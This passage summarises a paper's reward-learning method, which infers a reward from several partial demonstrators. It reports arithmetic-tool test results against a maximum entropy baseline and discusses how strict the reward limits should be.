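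A similar test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned score was higher for the correct response than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

The constraints alone allow a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. The method therefore picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as a pretrained language model before fine-tuning. Choosing the reward this way is another convention, but it uses information about which behaviour is bad.

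The stated limits matter more. If a limit is too strict, the set excludes the true reward, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it. The paper suggests that users who have to choose the limits start with loose ones and tighten them while monitoring validation performance.
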